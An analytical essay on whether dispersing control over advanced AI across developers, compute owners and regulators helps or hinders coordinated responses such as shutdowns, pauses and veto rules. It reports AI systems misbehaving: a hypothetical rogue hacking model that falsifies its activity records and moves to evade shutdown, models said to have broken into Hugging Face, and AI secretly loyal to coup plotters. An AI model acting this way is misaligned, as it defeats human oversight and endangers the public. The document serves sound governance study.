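# Whether dispersing control over advanced AI would prevent coordinated responses to its risks

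## What control over AI consists of and what a coordinated response requires

Control over advanced AI is dispersed when several independent parties, which may be companies, states or public institutions, each hold part of the power to build, run or stop the most capable systems. The opposite arrangement is a single central authority that can give binding orders to everyone within its reach who builds or runs such systems. Supporters of dispersal mostly fear capture, in which a person or small group takes over an institution, a company or a state and uses its powers for themselves. The main fear among supporters of a central authority is that nobody will be able to stop a dangerous system, or slow its makers down, in time. The debate is about how far protection against one of these dangers weakens protection against the other.

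Suppose a country merges its AI companies into one national project under the control of the head of government, and the project builds a system far better than anything outside it. No rival has a comparable system, and few outsiders have the skill to discover whether the engineers have given the AI a hidden loyalty to the head of government. The law may still limit what the project can do, but he can now ignore it because the courts and the legislature have no means of enforcing it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson treat this as a main risk of merging AI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

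*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines who in the United States could cut the electricity to a rogue AI system. In its invented case, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates logins that nobody has fully listed and sends the firm falsified records of its activity. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted copy. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. Even a lawful order would fail against a system that can move to other machines faster than officials can act.

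A few more independent AI developers would have weakened the head of government's position but would not have helped the hospitals. An official with the power to halt any AI system anywhere might have saved the hospitals, but an aspiring autocrat would want to fill that post more than any other.

### Five things that can be dispersed

"Control over AI" covers at least five separate things, and their holders in late 2026 are only partly the same.

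When people talk about dispersing control over AI, most have in mind the number of frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers five of the largest in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others working on frontier models.

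A partly different group controls compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use. In December 2025 OpenAI ran on the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic on about 1.2 million, both median estimates with wide margins. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and its own competitor Google. A few cloud companies could in principle stop either developer's work by refusing service. They have less control over a model that already exists because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, serving a model to users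 takes far less compute than training it and can be done at many more sites, which are smaller and harder to spot.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, can run the model on suitable hardware without anyone's permission. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and nobody can recall the copies. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured both gaps against models that the public can use, so developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

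Access is the ability to send requests to a model that runs on somebody else's machines, and a government can restrict it without touching the weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it cannot reliably sort its users by nationality. Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI opened its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The US government therefore had a large say for some days in who could use the newest systems, even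 though it had not built them.

The remaining component is the legal authority to order a halt, which has a weak basis in the United States. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no power to make developers submit their models for vetting. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to control access to an AI model, which officials had never done before. Users of a hosted model receive answers to their prompts but not the model's weights, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call that exchange an export.

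The Center for American Progress nonetheless describes the result as licensing in all but name. The administration reportedly settled a "voluntary" framework for frontier models in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published the text. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two sources are not independent. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the Department of Homeland Security a standing power to order leading AI companies to shut down or slow a model, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

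The European Union has firmer law. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask the provider of a highly advanced model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets the power over models as a power to require these steps, not just request them. That power extends to the European market, and no body can order a halt that binds developers in the United States, Europe and China together.

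### Dispersed projects and dispersed authority

Because these layers are separate, one can be concentrated while another stays dispersed. The European arrangement has many developers but, for the most advanced models, one regulator. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill sketches the reverse, with one developer and several countries overseeing it. A single project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, and it would be designed to prevent the leading country from using it to slide into dictatorship. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought expects this limit to make the plan easier to agree on and less likely to become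 bureaucratic. It also means that other countries could check the project only on the decisions listed in the treaty.

The word "centralised" easily blurs this difference. In Hadshar and Davidson's paper it means, as Davidson later clarified, that "there's just one project doing pre-training", the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Regulation that enforces good safety practice, or decides which new training runs may go ahead, does not make a system centralised in this sense. Davidson thinks the best versions of a world with several projects would include such regulation. The paper suggests working on an arrangement in which several projects would need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, held with little confidence, is that a single project would probably do more harm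 than good. That guess is about how many organisations should build AGI, and it doesn't settle whether one regulator should be able to stop them all.

A regulator of this kind can still do harm, because an office that can grant or refuse access to AI can do so selectively for political ends. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, but it would require only the kind of permission that the Commerce Department granted in June. The danger of a single authority therefore depends on the orders it can give. An authority that can only halt a model for everyone is less useful to a would-be autocrat than one that can also choose who keeps access.

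### Four responses and the time they allow

A response to a risk is coordinated if no party with control over AI can carry it out alone. Coordinated responses differ in how quickly they must happen and whose agreement they need. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Response | Time | Who must act or agree |
|---|---|---|
| Containing an incident | Hours to days | The developer, and whoever runs the machines and networks the system has reached |
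| Shutting down one model | Days | The company that holds the weights, or an official who can compel it |
| Pausing development | Months | All frontier developers, or the governments above them |
| International agreement | Years | The states in which frontier developers and their compute are located |

Containment leaves the least time for discussion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece that argues for the House bill Lieu sponsors. The people who have to act also change as an incident spreads. Colgan and colleagues describe six steps of escalation, which start with developers and the companies that deploy their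 models watching for trouble. Cloud providers and data-centre operators act next, then the firms that carry internet traffic, and finally the electricity utilities. One way they expect the early steps to fail is that nobody can agree quickly enough that a system is out of control.

A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop running a particular model or system at once. The June case shows how quickly such an order can work under good conditions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the letter's arrival at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline within hours. Anthropic obeyed the order even though it thought it unjustified, so the government did not need the company's agreement. The decision had taken longer than the shutdown. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw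 or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic had added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports. The shutdown was possible because one company, subject to American law, served both models from machines it could switch off. A letter to Moonshot would not stop other people from running the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro they have already downloaded.

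A pause is an agreed or ordered halt to some kind of AI development for a period. Pacing, which people publicly called for in September 2026, means that developers deliberately slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Either has to last for months to be of much use, and in that time the parties outside it catch up. If only the makers of closed models stopped, and open-weight developers kept their recent pace, the gap that Raschka measured would close in about three months. A pause therefore needs a stopping rule, which says how many parties, and which, must agree before work halts or may continue. The parties whose approval counts towards the rule are its keyholders, and a party whose agreement is indispensable is a veto player. Popular support cannot replace such a rule. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults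 say that AI development should pause, but no institution could turn this wish into an order to every developer.

Agreements between states are slower still. The countries behind Intelsat signed interim agreements in 1964, and the permanent ones came into force only in 1973. Even in the European Union, with the law already in place, the Commission could not enforce the duties of advanced-model providers until a year after those duties began. But if governments settle in advance who may issue a shutdown order, on what evidence and to whom, the order itself can go out in an afternoon. Without that preparation, the response to a four-day emergency would have to wait for years of negotiation.

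Whether dispersal looks like a safeguard or a hazard depends largely on takeoff speed, the number of actors, and how trustworthy a central body would be. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and the faster this happens, the fewer parties can be consulted before responding. Each additional actor makes it harder for any single party to dominate the rest, but also adds someone who can refuse to stop. A central body with the power to halt AI protects people only if it uses that power against dangerous systems and not against its opponents.

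## How dispersed control guards against a seizure of power

A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders or at least stay in their barracks, officials to carry out new policies, and most other people to keep going to work. Any of these groups can refuse. The case for dispersing control over AI starts from the possibility that AI could let a ruler govern without their cooperation.

In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Tom Davidson describes how coups work without AI. The interview is about *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report he published that year with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, the head of government stays in office and removes the limits on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is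 Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become an authoritarian state by 2020. Established democracies rarely suffer military coups, but they have recently been less successful at preventing executive coups.

A small group can win a military coup because soldiers care most about which side is going to win, a point Davidson takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so the plotters occupy a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on the lack of open resistance to make the claim believable. A tenth of the army may be enough, because soldiers who prefer the old government cannot safely find out how many others agree. Holding power afterwards takes wider cooperation. Davidson notes that military rulers in Ghana returned power to a more democratic government because discontent was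 so widespread.

Sufficiently capable AI would remove these limits step by step. A leader who wants to build a harsh surveillance system today has to find officials willing to run it and give them a justification they can believe in. He would need neither if AI systems followed his instructions. American service members are strongly attached to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president who asked them to keep him in power illegally would get little help. But robots and autonomous weapons could then replace soldiers, and Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal under current law to program military robots to obey the president. Finally, the new rulers could use AI to replace the workers whose discontent mattered so much in Ghana. A tenth of the military's AI systems would be enough to seize power if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during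 a constitutional crisis.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the automation of key state functions as a longer-run prospect. Before then, people with privileged or secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade important decision-makers one by one. Power is still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. But most people's share of power rests partly on the value of their work, and AI that displaced them would reduce that share.

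An AI system can refuse too, if its developer trains it to. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a description of the values it wants them to have. The document compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and it instructs Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of the text, because people normally grant that right only to humans such as soldiers and doctors.

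A refusal of this kind is weaker than a soldier's. Thousands of soldiers each decide for themselves, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training, and whoever holds the weights can retrain it. The company can also change the text. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the current version never uses the term "human rights". If one organisation controlled all the capable AI, its leaders could remove any refusal that got in their way.

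### What rival developers add

If an organisation independent of the plotters has AI about as good as theirs, its engineers can recognise a hidden loyalty in the plotters' AI that courts and journalists would miss. They also have a commercial reason to expose it. Davidson thinks that two companies would provide much of this protection. If they train their models by separate methods, each can use its own AI to look for secret loyalties in the other's. The armed forces could buy from both, using one company's system to operate a robot and giving the other's the ability to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems and get them to cooperate. By this reasoning, the independence of developers matters more than their number, and a sixth developer that copies the methods of the other five would add very little protection.

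Rivals also keep the plotters from being the only ones with the most capable AI. Executive coups are usually long contests between a leader and the courts, legislators and opponents who resist him. Hugo Chávez, for example, spent time in prison before he became Venezuela's autocrat. AI that gave excellent strategic advice could decide such a contest if the leader alone had it. Competing companies tend to prevent this unintentionally, because each has to sell its best models to keep up with the others, so judges, journalists and opposition parties can buy them.

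Customers and employees can leave one company for another when its conduct alarms them. Other countries benefit from this choice too. Davidson expects competition among American companies to lower the price the rest of the world pays for AI. A dictator who controlled all of these companies could order them to charge extortionate prices, which countries without their own advanced AI would have to pay.

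### The routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* considers plots by heads of state and by leaders of AI companies. Either could use AI that is loyal to them personally, or AI much better than anyone else can get. Having more developers would make some of these plots far harder but barely affect others.

Rival AI companies would help least against a president who openly makes the government's AI loyal to himself. They cannot install their own software on military robots, because the government controls the machines. A competing AI could analyse the president's plans and recommend resistance, but it would have no legal authority to act. Because the president would claim to be acting lawfully, anyone who tried to stop him might look like the one attempting a coup. He also needs only one willing supplier, which may be easier to find among more companies. Davidson's remedies for this route are mostly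 political: a broad agreement that government AI should follow the law, and that military systems should answer to many people instead of one.

A president who wanted exclusive access to the best AI would have to interfere heavily with its development, and each additional company would be one more to force into compliance. But a few companies may not be much of an obstacle. The US government's interventions in June 2026 fell well short of giving the president sole access, but they affected two of the three leading developers within about two weeks.

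Having more AI developers helps most against a company that builds secret loyalties into its models. Such a company already faces serious technical obstacles. A test invented five years after a model is sold might reveal its loyalty, and records of its training might survive. Military equipment would probably run on hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the plotters would have to corrupt all of them without alerting the armed forces' own reviewers. Competitors add more people who could find the loyalty. If they also supply AI to part of the armed forces, the plotters would not have full control.

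Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that a company might also be deterred by the risk that an AI able to hide its loyalty to the company was hiding goals of its own, in which case the company could lose everything by helping it to power. Davidson was only partly convinced, because a company confident enough to release the model would have little new reason to distrust it after adding the loyalty. But he agreed that a plotting company would want to spread its AI faster than its competitors spread theirs, and that fear of losing control might deter it.

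A company has exclusive access to its newest model by default, since it can use the model before selling it. A rival removes most of that advantage if its model is comparable but little if it is far behind, so for this route to seizing power, the number of developers matters less than how far apart their models are in capability.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned roughly that two unlikely steps would both have to succeed, each with a probability of about 40%, which gives 16%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a president or a company could make the attempt. He considers the risk much higher in China and Russia. Leaders there already face few checks, and new developers who must obey them would do little to restrain them.

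### The case against one Western project

In a Forethought paper published before the coup report, Hadshar and Davidson consider whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or close all but the leading one. They compare a single project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security (protecting model weights from theft).

A merger would end the competition between Western companies, which gives each a reason to neglect safety in order to be first. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller safety gain than this suggests, because teams inside a single project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has good effects, since companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

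The effect of a merger on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling the West's compute might speed up American work and lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to slow down in the dangerous period between human-level and superhuman AI. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, and a large project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. Pausing would also be politically harder if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China.

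Hadshar and Davidson oppose merging AI projects into one mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger removes the competitors who could expose wrongdoing, weakens the incentive to sell advanced AI to everyone else, and brings the remaining project closer to the government, since a president can be more closely involved with one project than with five. The project's designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. But a monopoly would follow such rules only as a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. They had seen no plan that would reliably hold a project to its rules once it had become enormously powerful.

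Hadshar and Davidson think that model weights would be harder to steal from a single project, which would have fewer systems to attack and the government's best protection. But thieves would also try harder, and perhaps earlier. China has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal from a single project than from one of several, so the extra security would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. One reader replied that companies differ in how much they care about security, and thieves can choose the weakest. In the reader's hypothetical example, an attacker with a one-in-three chance against each of three companies would succeed against at least one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% against a single project. A government could narrow that gap by holding every company to the same high standard, and Hadshar and Davidson believe it would be able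 and willing to do so.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do net harm, but they list several ways they could be wrong. Adequate security might be possible only for a single project. Regulation might fail to restrain racing, especially in a field so new. China might lack the compute to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. Somebody might invent a convincing way to stop a single project from abusing its power. The danger from AI itself might outweigh the danger of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen, and that doing either well depends heavily on a competent US government.

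They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law is another barrier to a merger. A government that wants close involvement for national security can get it through defence contracts.

### A moral objection and a more radical plan

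In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) objects to the concentration of power itself, comparing a dominant AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that lets its owner rule the world. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and he concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on safety.

Even a benevolent project would, in his view, wrong everyone else by gaining the power to take over the world, because they would then live at its mercy. He also argues that it might not stay benevolent, since people and organisations behave well partly because others reward good conduct and punish bad. A sufficiently powerful organisation escapes that pressure, its leaders stop hearing bad news, and its jobs attract people who want power. If there were three such projects instead of one, the other two could punish bad conduct, and customers could demand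 evidence that the models had no secret loyalties. He bases this argument on how human societies work, not on evidence specific to AI, though AI developers are also groups of people.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, wants to disperse control much further, by running AGI on a global network of computers with no owner. He is building such a system, called Hyperon, and so has a stake in the answer. He does not consider decentralisation safe in all circumstances. Its safety depends on seven conditions that he calls hinges:

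- whether AGI needs giant data centres;
- whether outsiders can observe what it is doing;
- whether it improves gradually or suddenly;
- whether somebody can copy it and run the copy alone;
- whether the shared system stays ahead of such copies;
- whether attack is easier than defence;
- whether the people in charge are well-meaning and competent.

Ordinary open-weight models fail Goertzel's test because anyone can download one, train away its safeguards and run it for any purpose. He expects a copy of his network to be much less useful because the network's strength would come from many programs working together and constantly updating a shared store of knowledge, so a thief would have only a snapshot. Hyperon's logical reasoning would also be easier to inspect than the inner workings of a language model.

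Goertzel acknowledges weak points in his plan. A stolen system a tenth as capable as the network might still be able to design a lethal pathogen. A state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself, and wealthy participants could gain control of the voting. The larger doubt is whether the plan will work as he hopes, since the most capable models today come from companies that use enormous amounts of compute. If AGI could run on ordinary computers around the world, people would be protected from a monopolist, but inspectors would have no large data centres to watch, and Goertzel accepts that nobody could enforce a pause in AI development.

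### Where the protection fails

The more modest case for two or three rival companies depends on their staying independent. Cotton-Barratt worries that a few projects could collude and recreate the monopoly, and mutual inspection by AI is useless if the inspectors don't report what they find. The leading developers also depend on each other commercially, as Anthropic does on Google for compute. Before AI, a plotter's success depended on the separate decisions of thousands of soldiers and officials. If AI replaced them, he might have to win over only two or three boards of directors, which is more protection than a single board would provide but far less than those thousands of people did.

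One government may also be able to command all the companies. The five large developers that Epoch AI follows all belong to American firms, and Davidson expects a few firms to have little bargaining power if a president demands AI without safeguards. Foreign developers and open-weight models are harder for a president to reach. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the public closed ones. If a president took over every American company, his opponents could therefore still use fairly advanced AI, provided they had the machines to run it. But no shutdown order can recall the published copies of these models, so they also make a coordinated response harder.

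A small lead could also become decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how a slight advantage in building more capable AI might compound until one country could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Rivals that started out nearly equal would then offer no protection. If foreign governments feared for their country's survival, they might risk nuclear war to stop the leader before that happened. Rival states can therefore check a seizure of power, but in a far more dangerous way than rival companies can.

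Hadshar and Davidson take the danger of a runaway lead seriously but think governments could make it very small. Outsiders could supervise how the leading company trains and uses its AI. The law could require the company to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the company to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute, which would limit its lead. Each of these measures needs an authority strong enough to impose it on the most powerful company in the world, because rivals alone cannot preserve the balance once one of them begins to pull ahead.

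### Whether more projects mean more gambles

A reader who replied to the Forethought paper thought it had missed the main argument for fewer projects. The reader compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and misaligned AIs (those pursuing goals their makers did not intend). The reader believes that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so a misaligned AI would do more harm than a safe one could repair, even if the safe one arrived three months earlier. If each project carried a 5% risk of disaster, the risk across five independent projects would be about 23%. A careful society would therefore build AGIs rarely, inspect each one, and use the safe ones to improve the odds before building another. More projects make that harder even when they are not racing, because no single process decides when to stop.

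Hadshar answered that more projects mean more attempts to solve the problem, and that going from one project to two or three might not increase the danger overall. She worried more about a misaligned AI with no equal than about one surrounded by powerful, well-behaved systems. Davidson went further and argued that a single responsible company could improve matters for everyone. It might find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

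The critic found this optimistic. A developer that shared a solution would be giving valuable secrets to competitors, and the critic had seen no sign in the previous year of a race to the top on safety. The critic also thought evidence of danger would have a limited effect unless somebody could make the other companies stop, which would already be a form of centralisation. Davidson supports such regulation, though he doesn't call it centralisation, so both agree that one developer's good conduct may not be enough if nobody can restrain the rest.

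Another reader objected that the whole verdict rests on a low estimate of the risk that AI takes over. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and acknowledges that the trade-off was not modelled. The size of this risk can change the verdict. Suppose, hypothetically, that a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, the merger cuts it by only two points and is a mistake, but if the risk is 40%, the merger cuts it by eight points and is well worth making. In the 2025 interview, Davidson put the risks of an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% each, so even his own estimates don't make dictatorship the larger danger.

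His replies to the critic also relied on the evidence at the time. He wrote that there was practically no empirical evidence that AI seeks power by default. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats it as an example of how automated research can weaken human oversight. The break-in does not establish that the models wanted power, but it gives some reason to rate the risk of losing control higher than a reader of the 2024 paper would have.

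Davidson expected the balance to change. He thought that for the AI of that time and the next few years, the benefits of one responsible company would far outweigh the harm from a reckless one. That could easily reverse once AI was superhuman, because a single reckless project might build AI that could design world-ending weapons. AI that could replace an army and a civil service would probably be close to that level. Rival developers may therefore be most dangerous when people most need them as protection against a coup.

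## How voting rules and vetoes decide whether a halt is possible

Giving many parties a veto makes a halt easy if work needs everyone's approval to continue, and nearly impossible if everyone has to approve the halt. Suppose five companies are each about to train a more capable model. If they agree that nobody starts until all five approve, any one company can hold the others back, but if they agree to carry on until all five want to stop, any one company can keep the work going. Control is equally dispersed under both rules, but they differ in what happens when the companies cannot agree.

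AI development currently continues by default. A worldwide pause would need the consent of every frontier developer or its government, although no one formally adopted that rule. Hadshar and Davidson think it is worth exploring an arrangement in which each large training run would need a central body's approval. Runs would then not go ahead by default, and the number of developers could stay the same.

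From the mid-seventeenth to the late eighteenth century, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could shout "I do not allow!" to end the session and cancel every law it had already passed. The nobles justified this *liberum veto* (free veto) on the grounds that they were all equal, so every measure needed the consent of all. The veto was also a check on the king. But existing law stayed in force when a measure failed, so a single deputy could block new taxes, a larger army or any reform of the state. A foreign power that wanted the country weak needed to bribe only one deputy, and in the eighteenth century foreign powers did. Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline.

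### When any one developer can go ahead

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study groups in which any member can act for everyone. In one invented case, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost a degree for all of them. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of such groups to act too often. It arises in their model even though all the members want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is.

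Suppose that each of *n* developers decides independently whether to release a dangerous model, and that each wrongly judges it safe with probability *p*. The probability that they all hold back is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one releases it is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, the chance of a release is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 64% with twenty.

In the full model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the project plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If a harmful project's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about half. The average estimate of a large group tends to be good, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem about majority votes.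 But the most optimistic member decides whether the project happens, and the larger the group, the more that member tends to overestimate its value. Auctions have the same problem because, as Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth the price.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but those of AI developers probably aren't, because their staff read the same research and use similar tests. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, five developers would behave like one. The chance that somebody released the model would stay at 5%, but all five would release it together. Suppose the developers share one judgement half the time and judge separately the other half. The chance that at least one of the five releases the model is then about 14%, and the chance that all five do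 is about 2.5%. If they always judged separately, the chance that all five released it would be roughly one in three million. Competition may also raise *p* for all of them at once.

The argument that rival developers can inspect each other's AI for hidden loyalties relies on those developers being independent. But their independence also makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge a danger that the others have recognised.

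Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they describe several ways to do this. People could share their evidence first, though disagreement often survives that. They could require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, since one agent's decision to act matters only when everyone else has decided not to. In a simple version of the model, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and 1 for four. They could leave the decision to one member, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. They could also hold a majority vote and obey it, which would reduce the five developers' chance of a wrongful release from 23% to about 0.1%, again assuming independent errors.

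Holding a vote requires deciding who can take part. If only those able to build a dangerous system can vote, the result will lean towards going ahead, because people who considered the work too dangerous and never developed the ability are left out. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. Including it seems unfair to those who will obey the result, but it can still proceed if it is excluded. Scientists have voluntarily halted research at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed by consensus, without a vote, to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced safety guidelines in February 1975.

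The main objection also comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, bases its case on this concession. However, successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. The objection is also weaker when nobody can undo the act. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret, but the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that wrongly delays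 a release can still release the model later.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to halts. When any one member can block a project, the same mathematics applies in reverse, and good projects fail because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A rule that let any single party halt AI development would produce too many halts for the same reason that unrestricted development produces too many releases.

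### How many keyholders should it take?

Some rules fall between "any one" and "all" by requiring *k* of *n* keyholders to agree to a halt. Suppose five keyholders judge independently, and each recognises a real danger with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1 when there is no danger. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that at least *k* of them call for a halt, which is the chance that one happens.

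| Keyholders who must agree to halt | Real dangers that lead to a halt | False alarms that lead to a halt | Captured keyholders who can force a halt | Captured keyholders who can block a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% | 5 | 1 |

The percentages in the third column are shares of the occasions when the keyholders consider a harmless system. If any one keyholder can order a halt, the group almost never misses a real danger, but it halts harmless work about two times in five. If all five must agree, needless halts practically disappear, but so do two-thirds of the justified ones, even though each keyholder recognizes a real danger four times out of five. Requiring three keyholders instead of one lowers the chance of halting a dangerous system by about six percentage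 points and removes nearly all the needless halts.

The best rule depends on how rare real dangers are and how much worse a missed danger is than a needless halt. Suppose one case in a hundred is a real danger. Requiring three keyholders to agree to a halt then gives the lowest expected harm if a missed danger is between about 4 and 140 times as bad as a needless halt. Requiring two is best between 140 and about 5,000 times, and one should be enough only above that. Someone who believes a missed danger could kill everyone may well accept a ratio that high, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident would choose two or three.

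These figures also assume that the keyholders judge independently. If all five rely on the same test, and so always agree, they stop 80% of real dangers and halt harmless work 10% of the time, no matter how many votes a halt requires. Correlation therefore makes a unanimity rule less dangerous and a one-keyholder rule less protective. For example, five officials who all rely on one developer's safety report provide little more protection than one official.

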